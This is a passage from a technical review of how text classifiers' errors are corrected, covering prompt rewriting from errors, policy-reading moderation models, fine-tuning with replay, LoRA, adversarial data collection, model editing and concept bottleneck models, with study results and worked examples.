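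Murty and colleagues then fine-tuned the original classifier on between 2 and 128 labelled texts to see how many it needed to match the patches. It needed over 100 on the star reviews and the marriage task. On the slang reviews, 16 were enough, but accuracy on the control test fell considerably as they added more, apparently because the classifier had learned that "bomb" is positive without learning in which contexts.

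This comparison probably makes fine-tuning look less efficient than it would be with flagged cases. The training texts were sampled from each dataset, and the original classifier was already right on 93% of the star reviews, so 100 of them would contain only about seven mispredictions. Labelling 100 reviews at 30 seconds each takes only 50 minutes. Patching also takes time, because someone has to read errors, write patches and, the first time, write templates for the artificial training data. The stronger argument for patches is that in the control test they corrected the slang reviews without breaking other predictions.

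T5-large is a small model from before instruction-following became standard. Murty and colleagues reported that GPT-3 had the same difficulty with inserted patches, but only from informal trials. The 63.8% figure therefore doesn't show how current models behave. The closest recent evidence comes from systems that write rules from a model's errors and put them in its prompt.

### Rewriting the prompt from its errors

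If a developer has a few hundred labelled texts, a language model can do the rewriting. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced a method called ProTeGi, which works as follows:

1. Run the current prompt on 64 labelled texts and collect the errors.
2. Show a language model the prompt with four of the errors, and ask for several reasons why the prompt could have led to them.
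3. For each reason, ask the model to rewrite the prompt so as to fix the problem, then to paraphrase the result.
4. Score a selection of the new prompts on labelled texts, keep the best four and repeat.

Revising prompts over several rounds improved F1 by an average of 15.3% over prompts that engineers had written in one quick pass. The four tasks were detecting hate speech, lies, Arabic sarcasm and attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. Scores peaked after about three rounds, and further rounds did not help or made the prompt worse.

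Step 4 is essential because the diagnosis in step 2 can be badly wrong. In one case, a user asked a chatbot about child grooming techniques "for my school project", and the classifier failed to flag this as an attempt to get round the chatbot's rules. The language model concluded that the prompt focused too narrowly on such attempts, and rewrote it to ask whether a message was about child grooming, which is a different task. A person who writes a rule from a single flagged case can make the same mistake, and can also catch it by trying the rule on other labelled texts first.

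It is also unclear how much the errors contribute to improving the prompt. Pryzant and colleagues compared ProTeGi with a method that only paraphrases the prompt and keeps the best-scoring versions, without using the errors. In their largest set of repeated runs, ProTeGi's accuracy was five percentage points higher on the chatbot attacks but only one or two points higher on the other three tasks.

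GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a more recent method, also has a language model reflect on failures and revise the prompt. A search that always revises the prompt with the best average score tends to get stuck, so GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one example, even if its average is lower. It drops such a prompt only if another matches or beats it across the individual examples. It then picks the next prompt to revise at random from those that remain, favouring those that do best on more examples. A prompt that handles an unusual case well can therefore stay available long enough to be useful. The reflection step can also include a person's written explanation of why the model erred.

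Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including competition mathematics and questions that require reading several documents. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2. With a smaller open model, GEPA averaged 54.9, while a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's parameters averaged 48.9 and used about six times as many trial runs. None of the tasks resembles sorting reviews by sentiment, so these gains may not carry over to ordinary text classification.

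Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Errors to Rules*, tested several methods on eight classification datasets, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their own method, ERGO, goes through the training texts in batches of 20. It shows the model both its errors and its correct answers, asks which labels it confuses and why, and has it rewrite the whole prompt, including the rules and the in-context examples. The correct answers are there to stop the model from writing a rule so broad that it breaks them. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the datasets and the average for all eight:

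| Dataset | 20 random examples | 20 varied examples | GEPA | ERGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (6 classes) | 87.8 | 89.3 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| Hate speech (2 classes) | 85.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 | 88.1 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (60 classes) | 90.1 | 89.2 | 89.4 | 87.8 |
| Newsgroup topics (20 classes) | 69.9 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 66.8 |
| Average of all eight | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.6 |

An instruction without rules or examples averaged 80.3%, so each method added about five points. But 20 labelled texts picked at random worked as well, on average, as any amount of error analysis. Cui and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Xing Zhang and colleagues, who found prompt optimisation "statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip" on four tasks.

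Error-driven rules did best where many errors had the same cause. In the question dataset, the class "human beings" includes questions about companies and armies, which is hard to guess from its name, and the model had put these questions under "entities". After one misclassified question about a Japanese electronics company, ERGO added a rule about organisations that corrected more than 25 test questions. For hate speech, a rule that a text must both target people for their identity and threaten or dehumanise them raised accuracy from 68% to 86.8% in one step. In both cases the model could already interpret the texts and lacked only the dataset's definition of the class. On newsgroup topics, where the errors were spread over many overlapping classes, the rules did worse than examples.

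These results show that recent models can apply a written rule to texts that share few words with it, which T5 largely failed to do when the rule was simply inserted in its input. Recent models still apply some rules too broadly. For example, a rule that profanity alone is not hate speech led the model to miss gendered slurs. On the question dataset, accuracy with ERGO was 5.5 points higher than with varied examples on "human beings", but 3.4 points lower on locations and 4.4 points lower on abbreviations.

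The gain in accuracy also depends on the model. When each model wrote and applied its own rules, accuracy rose by 8.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.5 for Mistral Large 3, but only 1.2 for Gemma 3 27B, a gain that could be due to chance. A stronger model can also write the rules for a weaker one. Haiku reached 82.9% with prompts refined by Sonnet, about the same as with prompts it refined itself. All these models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may well follow rules more precisely.

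*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) sorts errors into categories and has a language model write advice for each one, with an example of a wrong and a right answer. A careful reviewer would do something similar by hand after grouping flagged cases by cause.

### What non-programmers achieve in 15 minutes

All of these methods need labelled texts and someone to run the software. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024, presented at the CHI conference in 2025) examined what people without programming experience can do by themselves. The 37 participants, mostly undergraduates, imagined that they ran a YouTube channel and wanted to filter the comments on videos about gun control. Each first labelled 100 comments as "keep" or "remove" to create a personal test set.

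Participants then built a filter in three ways, in random order, with 15 minutes for each. In the first, they labelled comments to train a small classifier, which selected the comments with the least certain predictions for labelling next. In the second, they wrote keyword rules, such as removing any comment that contains both an insult and the name of a party. In the third, they described unwanted comments in plain English for a 2023 version of GPT-4, and could add examples. The researchers saved each filter every 30 seconds and scored it on the participant's own test set.

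Prompting led throughout. The table shows its average advantage in F1, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Time | Over labelling | Over keyword rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.159 | 0.155 |
| 10 minutes | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| 15 minutes | 0.141 | 0.105 |

On average, the prompted filters reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and then levelled off. The keyword rules kept improving and closed about a third of the gap by the end, but it is unclear whether they would have caught up in an hour.

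Accuracy was almost identical for all three methods. Prompting had a higher F1 because it found more of the unwanted comments. Its recall was 0.23 higher than that of the keyword rules, and participants wanted to remove about 35 of their 100 test comments, so the prompts caught roughly eight more of them. Since accuracy was almost the same, the prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake the person minds more, and participants disagreed about this.

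The design of the system helps explain why progress stalled. GPT-4 checked each comment against each of the participant's descriptions separately, and the filter removed a comment if any description matched. Adding a description could therefore catch more unwanted comments but could hardly ever stop the filter from removing a wanted one. To do that, participants had to make an existing description more specific, which they found harder and did less often. Several couldn't get GPT-4 to distinguish a mild insult from a serious one, or a threat from a harmless use of the word "shoot". One pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example and found that the filter still let it through. Another couldn't work out why the filter had removed "Jessica is the best".

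When their descriptions stopped working, many participants imitated the other two methods, labelling and writing rules, within the prompt. Some listed forbidden words, and others pasted in misclassified comments as examples, in four cases more than five. Wang and colleagues found no clear overall favourite among the three methods. Labelling was the least tiring, and it suited people who could recognise an unwanted comment but couldn't say why it was unwanted. Prompting required participants to read fewer comments, 53 on average against 133 for labelling and 127 for rules, which matters when the comments are abusive.

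The study measured how well people build a filter from scratch, and correcting errors was only part of that task. GPT-4 processed comments in batches of ten to save time, which may have made it less reliable. A current model would probably misread fewer descriptions, but participants would still have to work out what distinguishes the comments they want from those they don't.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

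Large platforms have already written down such distinctions in their moderation policies. Bluesky's policy has about 3,000 words and Meta's about 26,000. If a model reads the policy with each post, editing a sentence of the policy could in principle correct its errors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is built to work this way, and *CourtGuard* (2026) includes the 20-billion-parameter version in an evaluation of safety classifiers.

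In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested prompting on 4,000 Bluesky posts, many of them with images. Two of the researchers labelled each post independently, and a third settled disagreements. Every prompt gave the models short definitions of the labels, and some added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules with exceptions, or both. With definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules helped most, roughly halving the share of posts that the models flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%.

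On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 with the full policy had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Gemma 4, an open model, scored 0.52 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.41. People had judged 2.7% of these posts harmful, so the scores depend on about 27 posts. Gemini's advantage over Bluesky's system is large enough to take seriously, but a few posts could account for the difference between Gemini and Gemma.

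Majumdar and colleagues also replaced the detailed policy with past decisions, giving the models ten examples for each label and ten harmless posts. When the examples were typical of their label, Gemini scored 0.59, about the same as with the policy, but cost 2.7 times as much. Gemma found more of the harmful posts but raised more false alarms and took about 6.5 times as long.

Choosing the examples most similar to the new post, as MemPrompt does with its corrections, worked much worse because the models then flagged too many posts. This was probably because Bluesky had moderated all the retrieved examples, so a harmless post appeared in the prompt among similar posts labeled harmful. A memory that holds only misclassified cases could have the same effect if most of the errors go in one direction. Storing some correct predictions too might help.

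Classifiers trained specifically for safety did badly on this test. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised this to 0.24, still well below the 0.44 of Llama 4 Scout, the general model it is based on. Shieldstral, trained to follow whatever policy it is given, caught 96% of the harmful posts but flagged 34% of all posts, for an F1 of 0.13.

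This doesn't mean that trained classifiers are worse in general, because Llama Guard learned to judge chatbot conversations by different rules, and neither model was trained on Bluesky's decisions. A small classifier can do very well when its training matches the task. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one whose F1 on nine safety benchmarks is competitive with that of models 23 to 90 times its size, and which processes texts 16 times as fast. Speed matters at this scale. Running Gemini with the full policy cost about $49 for the 4,000 posts, or roughly $12,000 per million.

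The main advantage of a written policy is that a platform can change it in an afternoon, while a trained classifier may need new labels and further training. But Majumdar and colleagues did not test how decisions change when someone edits the policy, and they list this as an open question. They found that 95% to 96% of a model's predictions stayed the same when they varied how much of the policy it received. On a platform with a million posts a day, the other 4% to 5% would be 40,000 to 50,000 changed decisions a day, and some of those changes would turn correct decisions into errors.

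## Fine-tuning on the flagged cases

Small classifiers such as BERT can't use a correction written in a prompt, so developers usually correct them by fine-tuning. It is hard to correct the flagged cases this way without causing errors on other inputs.

### The procedure

A developer who has a few hundred flagged cases with confirmed labels can proceed as follows:

1. Set aside some of the flagged cases, and a random sample of other labelled texts, for the final test.
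2. Choose which parameters to train.
3. Mix the remaining flagged cases with texts from the original training set.
4. Train with small steps, and check the score on the development set after every pass through the data.
5. Stop when that score no longer improves. Then run the old and the new classifier on the test texts, and count the corrected and the newly broken cases.

The random sample in step 1 is necessary because the old classifier, by definition, gets every flagged case wrong. With two classes, a new classifier that guessed at random would seem to have corrected half of the held-out flagged cases.

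Training only the classification head in step 2 takes the least compute. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, and a head for five star ratings has 3,845 of them. Training the head changes how the classifier weighs the features the backbone extracts from a text. But if the backbone represents two texts almost identically, no change to the head will separate them. Training all the parameters can separate them, but it risks changing more predictions on other texts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

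The amount of old data to mix in depends on the number of flagged cases. Guo retrained on the whole training set, about 15% of which was relabelled texts. A developer with only a few hundred flagged cases may have to repeat them many times for them to have any effect.

Step 4 needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is. For a text x with the right label y, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −ln p(y | x)

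where p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is 0.5 and 2.3 if it is 0.1, so confident mistakes count most. Training adds up the loss over a batch of texts and changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the total:

new value = old value − η × (slope of the loss for that parameter)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If training goes on too long, the classifier memorises the flagged cases, so the developer checks the development set. Valdes Gonzalez found that the validation score usually peaked within the first pass, but the smallest training set in that study had 25,000 texts. Training on a few hundred flagged cases will probably take several passes.

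### One training step

A very small classifier shows how a correction can make other predictions wrong. Suppose it adds up the weights of the words in a text and converts the sum s into a probability of "positive" with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−s). The word "bomb" has a weight of −1 and all other words have a weight of 0.

"The tacos were the bomb" is praise. If the classifier uses only the words "tacos" and "bomb", the sum is −1 and the probability of "positive" is 0.27, so it wrongly predicts "negative". "The show was a bomb", which means that the show flopped, also gets 0.27, and "negative" is the correct prediction for that sentence.

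For this kind of classifier, a training step with learning rate η adds η × (y − p) to the weight of every word in the text, where y is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. With a learning rate of 2, a step on the taco review adds 2 × (1 − 0.27) = 1.46 to the weights of both its words. The weight of "bomb" rises from −1 to 0.46 and that of "tacos" from 0 to 1.46. The sum for the taco review is now 1.92 and its probability 0.87, which corrects the error. But the sum for the show review has also risen, to 0.46, and its probability to 0.61, so the classifier now calls it positive, making it a newly broken case.

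If the developer trains on both reviews in the same step, the show review adds 2 × (0 − 0.27) = −0.54 to "show" and "bomb". The weight of "bomb" ends up at −0.08, and both predictions are right:

| Text | Right label | Before | After a step on the taco review | After a step on both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tacos, bomb | Positive | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| show, bomb | Negative | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
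| tacos, cold | Negative | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Training on old texts along with new ones is called replay. It protects only the replayed texts and others like them. In the last row, the classifier has learned from a single review to treat tacos as a positive sign, and replaying the show review doesn't correct that.

Real classifiers make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale, as Murty and colleagues' classifier did after fine-tuning on slang reviews. In the CLEAR study, the classifier also did worse on the development set after fine-tuning on mispredictions.

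### Errors that arrive in a stream

Users of a deployed model keep finding errors, so a developer may fine-tune it repeatedly. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of this in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*. Their task was answering questions about a passage, but the procedure would be the same for a classifier.

They trained BART-base, a small language model, on questions about Wikipedia articles and then gave it 100 batches of 64 questions. A growing share of the questions came from other sources, such as trivia and web searches. After each batch, the model trained on the questions it had just got wrong, using the datasets' answers in place of a person's corrections.

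Lin and colleagues measured the share of errors that the model answered correctly right after training on them, and its success rate on questions as they arrived. They also measured its accuracy on the original training questions, on all earlier questions in the stream, and on held-out questions from the same sources as the stream.

Plain fine-tuning corrected 97.4% of the errors at once, and every other method also corrected more than 95%. The differences appeared later. The table shows accuracy in percent at the end of the stream:

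| Method | Original training questions | Earlier questions in the stream | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.3 | 36.1 | 31.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.2 | 77.7 | 48.9 |
| Penalty on any parameter change | 71.1 | 83.6 | 51.2 |
| Penalty weighted by importance | 68.6 | 85.7 | 53.3 |
| Replay of random examples | 78.1 | 86.5 | 52.7 |
| Replay of high-loss examples | 80.7 | 91.0 | 50.8 |
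| One training run on all the errors | 83.8 | 93.8 | 56.2 |

Plain fine-tuning did much better than leaving the model unchanged, except on the original questions, where accuracy fell by 14 points. The fine-tuned model also forgot many of its corrections. If it had forgotten nothing, it would have scored almost 100% on the earlier questions in the stream, because it had either answered each one correctly the first time or trained on the answer.

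The two penalties are forms of regularisation, which here means adding a term to the loss that discourages large changes:

total loss = loss on the errors + λ × Σ (new value − old value)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weighted version, elastic weight consolidation, multiplies each parameter's term in the sum by an estimate of how much the model's earlier predictions depend on that parameter. It did best on held-out questions among the continual methods in the table, though they all scored within about four points of one another.

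Replay better preserved accuracy on the original questions. For each update, Lin and colleagues added 32 stored examples to the new errors. They could draw these at random, or do a trial update first and choose the examples with the highest loss after it. The second method takes more computing, but it kept accuracy on the original questions at its starting level. Replay requires the old training data, which developers who trained their own classifier normally have.

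The last row of the table shows the original model after training once on all the errors it made in the stream, mixed with some of the old data. It did best in every column. The comparison slightly favors this method, because the uncorrected model makes more errors and so provided about 4,100 corrections to learn from, against about 3,000 for plain fine-tuning. Even so, the result is a reason to collect flagged cases and retrain from the original classifier now and then, instead of training a little after every complaint. But the classifier makes more errors in the meantime. The uncorrected model answered 35.4% of the questions correctly as they arrived, compared with 53.5% for the model with plain fine-tuning.

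### Predicting what the model will forget

Replay would work better if the developer knew which old texts the model was likely to forget. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) tried to predict this for BART0 and FLAN-T5, two language models trained on many tasks.

The affected texts can have nothing obvious in common with the corrected one. In one case, Jin and Ren corrected FLAN-T5's answer to a multiple-choice question about public relations research. The model then wrongly judged whether "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" are duplicates, which it had got right before. The correction had lowered the model's scores for the words "not" and "duplicates", which did not matter for the public relations question because neither word was a plausible answer to it. Part of that change carried over to the question about losing weight, where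 the two words' scores were almost tied, and reversed their order.

The taco example follows the same rule. Training raised the score of the taco review by 2.92, from −1 to 1.92. The show review shares one of its two words, and its score rose by half as much, 1.46. For a language model, Jin and Ren derive the approximate relation

change for old text ≈ K(old, new) × K(new, new)⁻¹ × change for new text

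where K measures how similarly two texts depend on the model's parameters. In the toy classifier, K is simply the number of shared words. In a language model, it is too expensive to compute if all the parameters are being trained. Jin and Ren therefore trained a small model to estimate it, which worked for BART0 but not for FLAN-T5.

Their more reliable method uses a trained model instead of the formula. The model compares the internal representations of an old and a new text, takes into account how often earlier corrections caused errors on the old text, and predicts whether the old text will be forgotten. Its F1 was 67.2 for BART0, compared with 55.8 for a prediction based only on how often each text had been forgotten before. For the 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5, the scores were 51.5 and 48.4. These scores are modest, partly because only 1% to 10% of the old texts are forgotten.

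The predictions were still good enough to improve replay. The table shows how far accuracy on the old tasks fell, as a percentage of its original level, after a series of corrections to all the parameters:

| What the model replayed | BART0 | FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| Random old texts | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Texts most often forgotten before | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Texts predicted to be forgotten | 1.6 | 0.6 |
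| Texts actually forgotten | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A simple record of which texts had gone wrong after earlier corrections worked about as well as the trained predictor for FLAN-T5, but not for BART0, which was fragile in general. Correcting just one error in BART0, with a higher learning rate than in the series, reduced its accuracy on the old tasks by an average of 8.0%.

Jin and Ren needed predictions because running a large model on all its old data after every correction takes too long. A small classifier can be rerun on all its old data each time. Valdes Gonzalez estimates that running BERT on a million film reviews costs about $25, so checking 100,000 old texts would cost about $2.50. The developer can then add any texts it newly misclassifies to the training data and fine-tune the original classifier again.

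### Training fewer parameters

A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, as many matrices in BERT-base do, it contains 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. Training changes only the numbers in B and A. LoRA rests on the assumption, explained in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), that the changes a model needs for a new task are simple enough to fit into the product of B and A. The developer can remove the added matrices to get the original classifier back.

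LoRA usually causes less forgetting than training all the parameters, possibly because the model also learns less. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT-base learned several classification tasks in turn, including recognising paraphrases and judging grammar. As it learned the later tasks, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Yet the final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA. Since the LoRA version had forgotten almost nothing, it must have learned the tasks less well in the first place.

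Flagged cases belong to the task the classifier already performs, so forgetting should be milder than in that experiment. The closest evidence, from Jin and Ren, is less favourable to LoRA. After a series of corrections to FLAN-T5 without replay, accuracy on the old tasks had fallen by 5.5% with LoRA and 3.3% with full fine-tuning. Only 67.4% of the corrections still held with LoRA, compared with 82.6% with full fine-tuning. The settings may partly explain LoRA's worse results, as *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning.

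*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also treats the remaining losses as serious, and proposes a penalty, similar to elastic weight consolidation, for changing the parts of B and A that the model's earlier abilities depend on most. LoRA is still not a substitute for mixing in old data, and the computing it saves matters little for a classifier as small as BERT.

### Rounds of human-found errors

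Besides collecting errors from ordinary use, a developer can pay people to look for them. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, did this for a RoBERTa classifier that detects hate speech. They first trained it on 11 public datasets with about 469,000 texts. Trained annotators then wrote texts to fool it and immediately saw its prediction for each one. After the round, the researchers trained a new classifier with the new texts added, and the annotators tried to fool that one. After four rounds they had 41,255 texts.

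From the second round on, the annotators made half of the texts by editing the other half just enough to reverse the label. They might replace a minority group with "the local council", for example, or turn an insult into praise. Like training on the taco review and the show review together, this gives the classifier similar words with opposite labels. For the originals, they worked from a list of known weaknesses in the second round and took ideas from real hate sites in the third and fourth.

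The table shows how often the annotators fooled each classifier, and its macro F1 on test texts from the first and last rounds:

| Classifier in use | Texts that fooled it | Macro F1, round 1 texts | Macro F1, round 4 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 54.7% | 44.8 | 60.9 |
| Round 2 | 34.3% | 90.2 | 60.9 |
| Round 3 | 27.8% | 91.4 | 74.8 |
| Round 4 | 27.7% | 92.0 | 76.0 |

Training on the first round's texts doubled the score on other texts from that round, but did not improve the score on the kind of texts that annotators wrote later. A developer who tested the second classifier only on held-out errors from the first round would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

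The next round of data helped much more widely. A classifier trained only on the roughly 8,000 training texts from round 2 scored 74.9 on the round 4 texts, the same as the third classifier, which was trained on all the data so far. The edited pairs are a likely reason, but the list of weaknesses was also new in that round, and Vidgen and colleagues did not test the two separately. The older data still helped preserve earlier gains, since the classifier trained on round 2 alone scored only 80.7 on the round 1 texts, compared with 91.4 when the older data were included.

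The old texts vastly outnumbered the new ones, so the researchers also had to decide how much weight to give the new texts. They tried several ratios on the development sets and chose to repeat the round 1 texts five times and the round 2 texts a hundred times. Without repetition, the third classifier would have scored 71.6 instead of 74.8 on the round 4 texts.

One round made the classifier worse at recognising harmless texts. On HateCheck, a set of short test cases in the style of CheckList, the second classifier correctly labelled 91% of the hateful texts but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share of harmless texts than the first classifier. Of the texts added in round 1, 65% were hateful, which may have made it too likely to label texts as hateful. Vidgen and colleagues made the later rounds half hateful and half harmless, and the fourth classifier correctly labelled 95% of the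 hateful texts and 93% of the harmless ones. A developer whose flagged cases are mostly missed hate speech could run into the same problem, and should add harmless texts to balance them.

Accuracy on HateCheck as a whole rose from 60% to 95%. Part of this gain probably comes from the list of weaknesses in round 2, which largely overlapped with what HateCheck tests. By contrast, the fall in the table's error rate from 54.7% to 27.7% may understate how much the classifier improved, because the annotators became more skilled over time.

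The method is expensive. It took 20 annotators, working flexible hours over four months at £16 an hour, plus experts to review disputed texts. Small teams also have habits that a classifier can learn. In round 2, scores dropped substantially when the researchers tested the classifier on texts by annotators whose work was not in the training data. After that, they took about half of each test set from such annotators.

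### Editing one mistake at a time

Some errors need to be fixed before the next round of training. Model editing methods are designed to correct a single mistake within seconds and leave everything else unchanged.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, add one artificial neuron to the classifier for each mistake. The neuron goes into the last layer of the backbone and changes that layer's output as follows:

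new output = old output + a × v

Here a is the neuron's activation, which depends on the text, and v is a list of numbers that pushes the prediction towards the right label. Training adjusts the neuron so that a is large for the misclassified text and close to zero for 40,000 stored texts from the training data. The original parameters do not change.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a BERT classifier that judges whether factual claims are true. They ran it through 10,496 texts, on which the original classifier made 1,231 mistakes, and corrected each mistake as it came up:

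| Method | Corrections made | Still right at the end | Rephrased versions also right | Test accuracy, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a penalty | 1,250 | 16% | 54% | 100.2% |
| Stored cases with their labels | 1,588 | 100% | 89% | 70.9% |
| Transformer-Patcher | 998 | 100% | 82% | 100.0% |

The penalty in the first row discouraged changes to the classifier's predictions on old texts. It preserved those predictions, but each new correction tended to undo earlier ones. The method in the second row looks up similar past mistakes and returns their stored label. It retained every correction but applied the labels to far too many texts, creating hundreds of new mistakes.

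Transformer-Patcher needed 233 fewer corrections than the number of mistakes the original classifier made, so some of the new neurons must have corrected errors on later texts before anyone flagged them. Yet accuracy on the separate test set stayed at 76.9%. Huang and colleagues suggest the test texts were of a different kind, since the original classifier was right on 88.3% of the texts in the stream. If so, the corrections helped only with texts similar to the flagged ones.

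This comparison also didn't use the best available fine-tuning method. The classifier was trained on one mistake at a time until the label changed, without replaying earlier mistakes. In shorter runs of about 60 mistakes, fine-tuning all the parameters with no penalty kept 83% of the corrections.

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, a method that keeps its corrections in a separate list, so deleting an entry undoes its correction. Each entry contains the internal representation of a mistaken text, a replacement that leads to the right label, and a radius. When the representation of a new text falls within an entry's radius, the classifier uses the replacement. Otherwise it works as before. If a new mistake lands near an existing entry with the same label, GRACE widens that entry's radius to include it. If the labels differ, GRACE shrinks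 that entry's radius and adds a new entry.

The test was to sort US Supreme Court cases by topic with a BERT classifier trained on cases up to 1982. Some categories had changed since. In the training data, for instance, First Amendment cases counted as civil rights cases, while in the later cases they had their own category. The classifier got only 55% of the cases from 1991 to 2009 right, and Hartvigsen and colleagues corrected the errors one by one. Afterwards, accuracy in percent was:

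| Method | Cases from 1982 to 1991 | Corrected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 52 | 52 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 67 | 50 |
| Regular retraining on all corrections | 67 | 83 |
| GRACE | 81 | 82 |

GRACE has the best balance, but it still loses accuracy on the older cases. Hartvigsen and colleagues report 99% accuracy on those cases before any editing, which would mean a loss of 18 points. The real loss may be smaller, because elsewhere they give 99% as the score on the training set. More importantly, they didn't let any method in the table use the old training data, because such data is often private or too large. For someone who still has the data, the natural alternative is to retrain on the corrections and the old cases together, which the study doesn't test.

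Both methods make the model larger or slower. Adding a thousand neurons increased the size of BERT by 1.4%, and GRACE made a question-answering model take about a third longer per question. Huang and colleagues recommend using their patches only as a first response, then periodically fine-tuning the model on the accumulated mistakes and removing the patches.

### Fine-tuned small models against prompted large ones

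A developer whose small classifier makes too many errors could also replace it with a large prompted model, though neither kind of model is more accurate on every task.

Fine-tuning has the greatest advantage when the boundary between the classes is hard to describe. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) reports on a classifier that decides whether a user's question is clear or needs a follow-up question. A model with three billion parameters reached 96.6% accuracy after training with LoRA. The same model reached 64.8% with a prompt, and GPT-4o, the best prompted model, reached 79.4%. The prompted models each erred mostly in one direction. GPT-5.6 Sol called too many questions ambiguous, while GPT-4o called too many clear. A better definition in the prompt might correct some of these errors.

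The gap is smaller in *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), where the task was to find sentences in German climate news that present a threat or a solution. BERT, trained on thousands of sentences, had an F1 of 0.83, and a large model with eight examples in its prompt had 0.78. Adding the preceding sentence to BERT's input had raised its F1 by about ten points, twice the difference between the two methods. Some errors that look like a weakness of the model may come from missing context, which training on flagged cases will not supply.

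On more familiar tasks, large models prompted without any examples often match or beat fine-tuned BERT-like models. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) found this in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, which compared the two approaches on the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, the topics of news articles and speeches, and the genre of web pages. They still consider the smaller fine-tuned models more practical for labelling large collections.

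Labelled texts almost certainly help small models more in training than in the prompt. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) used the same examples both ways, and fine-tuning was more accurate by over 30 percentage points. Larger models use examples in a prompt much better. Valdes Gonzalez raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's macro F1 on film-review phrases from 91.8 to 94.4 by adding a few examples to the prompt. That matched a BERT trained on 47,000 phrases, but Claude cost about 77 times as much to run.

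These studies mostly train on whole datasets, so they don't show how much a few dozen flagged cases would improve an existing classifier.

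## Correcting the concepts behind a single prediction

Unlike fine-tuning, a concept intervention can correct one prediction without changing the classifier, but it only works with a concept bottleneck model.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for images in 2020, and most of the research still uses images. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on these models and listed the ten most common datasets. The most common, a collection of bird photographs, appeared in 72 papers. CEBaB, the only text dataset on the list, appeared in four.

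### From text to concepts to label

In Koh and colleagues' image models, a layer of the network has one unit for each concept. Doing the same in a language model would reduce a representation of several hundred numbers to four, one per concept, and lose much of its information about the text. In their 2023 paper, Tan and colleagues therefore kept the representation and added a small layer after it. This layer computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each concept. A high activation for "food" means that the review praises the food, a low one means that it complains about the food, and one in between means that it doesn't mention the food. A final layer scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations.

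The classifier learns from the concept labels and the final labels together, through a combined loss:

L = L_label + γ × L_concepts

Both terms are cross-entropy losses, and the constant γ weights the concept errors. If γ is too small, the classifier can learn to predict ratings well from a "noise" activation that has little to do with noise. Tan and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1 and found that the results were sensitive to γ.

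This is joint training, one of three ways to train a bottleneck:

| Training | Backbone and concept layer | What the label layer learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Learn from the concept labels only | The true concept values |
| Sequential | Learn from the concept labels first, then stay fixed | The predicted activations |
| Joint | Learn from concept labels and final labels together | The predicted activations |

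Independent training fits the label layer to correct concept values, which are what a person supplies when intervening. It therefore seems the natural choice for interventions, but in normal use the layer receives predicted activations, with errors that were absent from its training data. On reviews, Tan and colleagues found that joint training gave the best scores for both concepts and labels, whereas the three training methods had performed about equally in earlier work on images.

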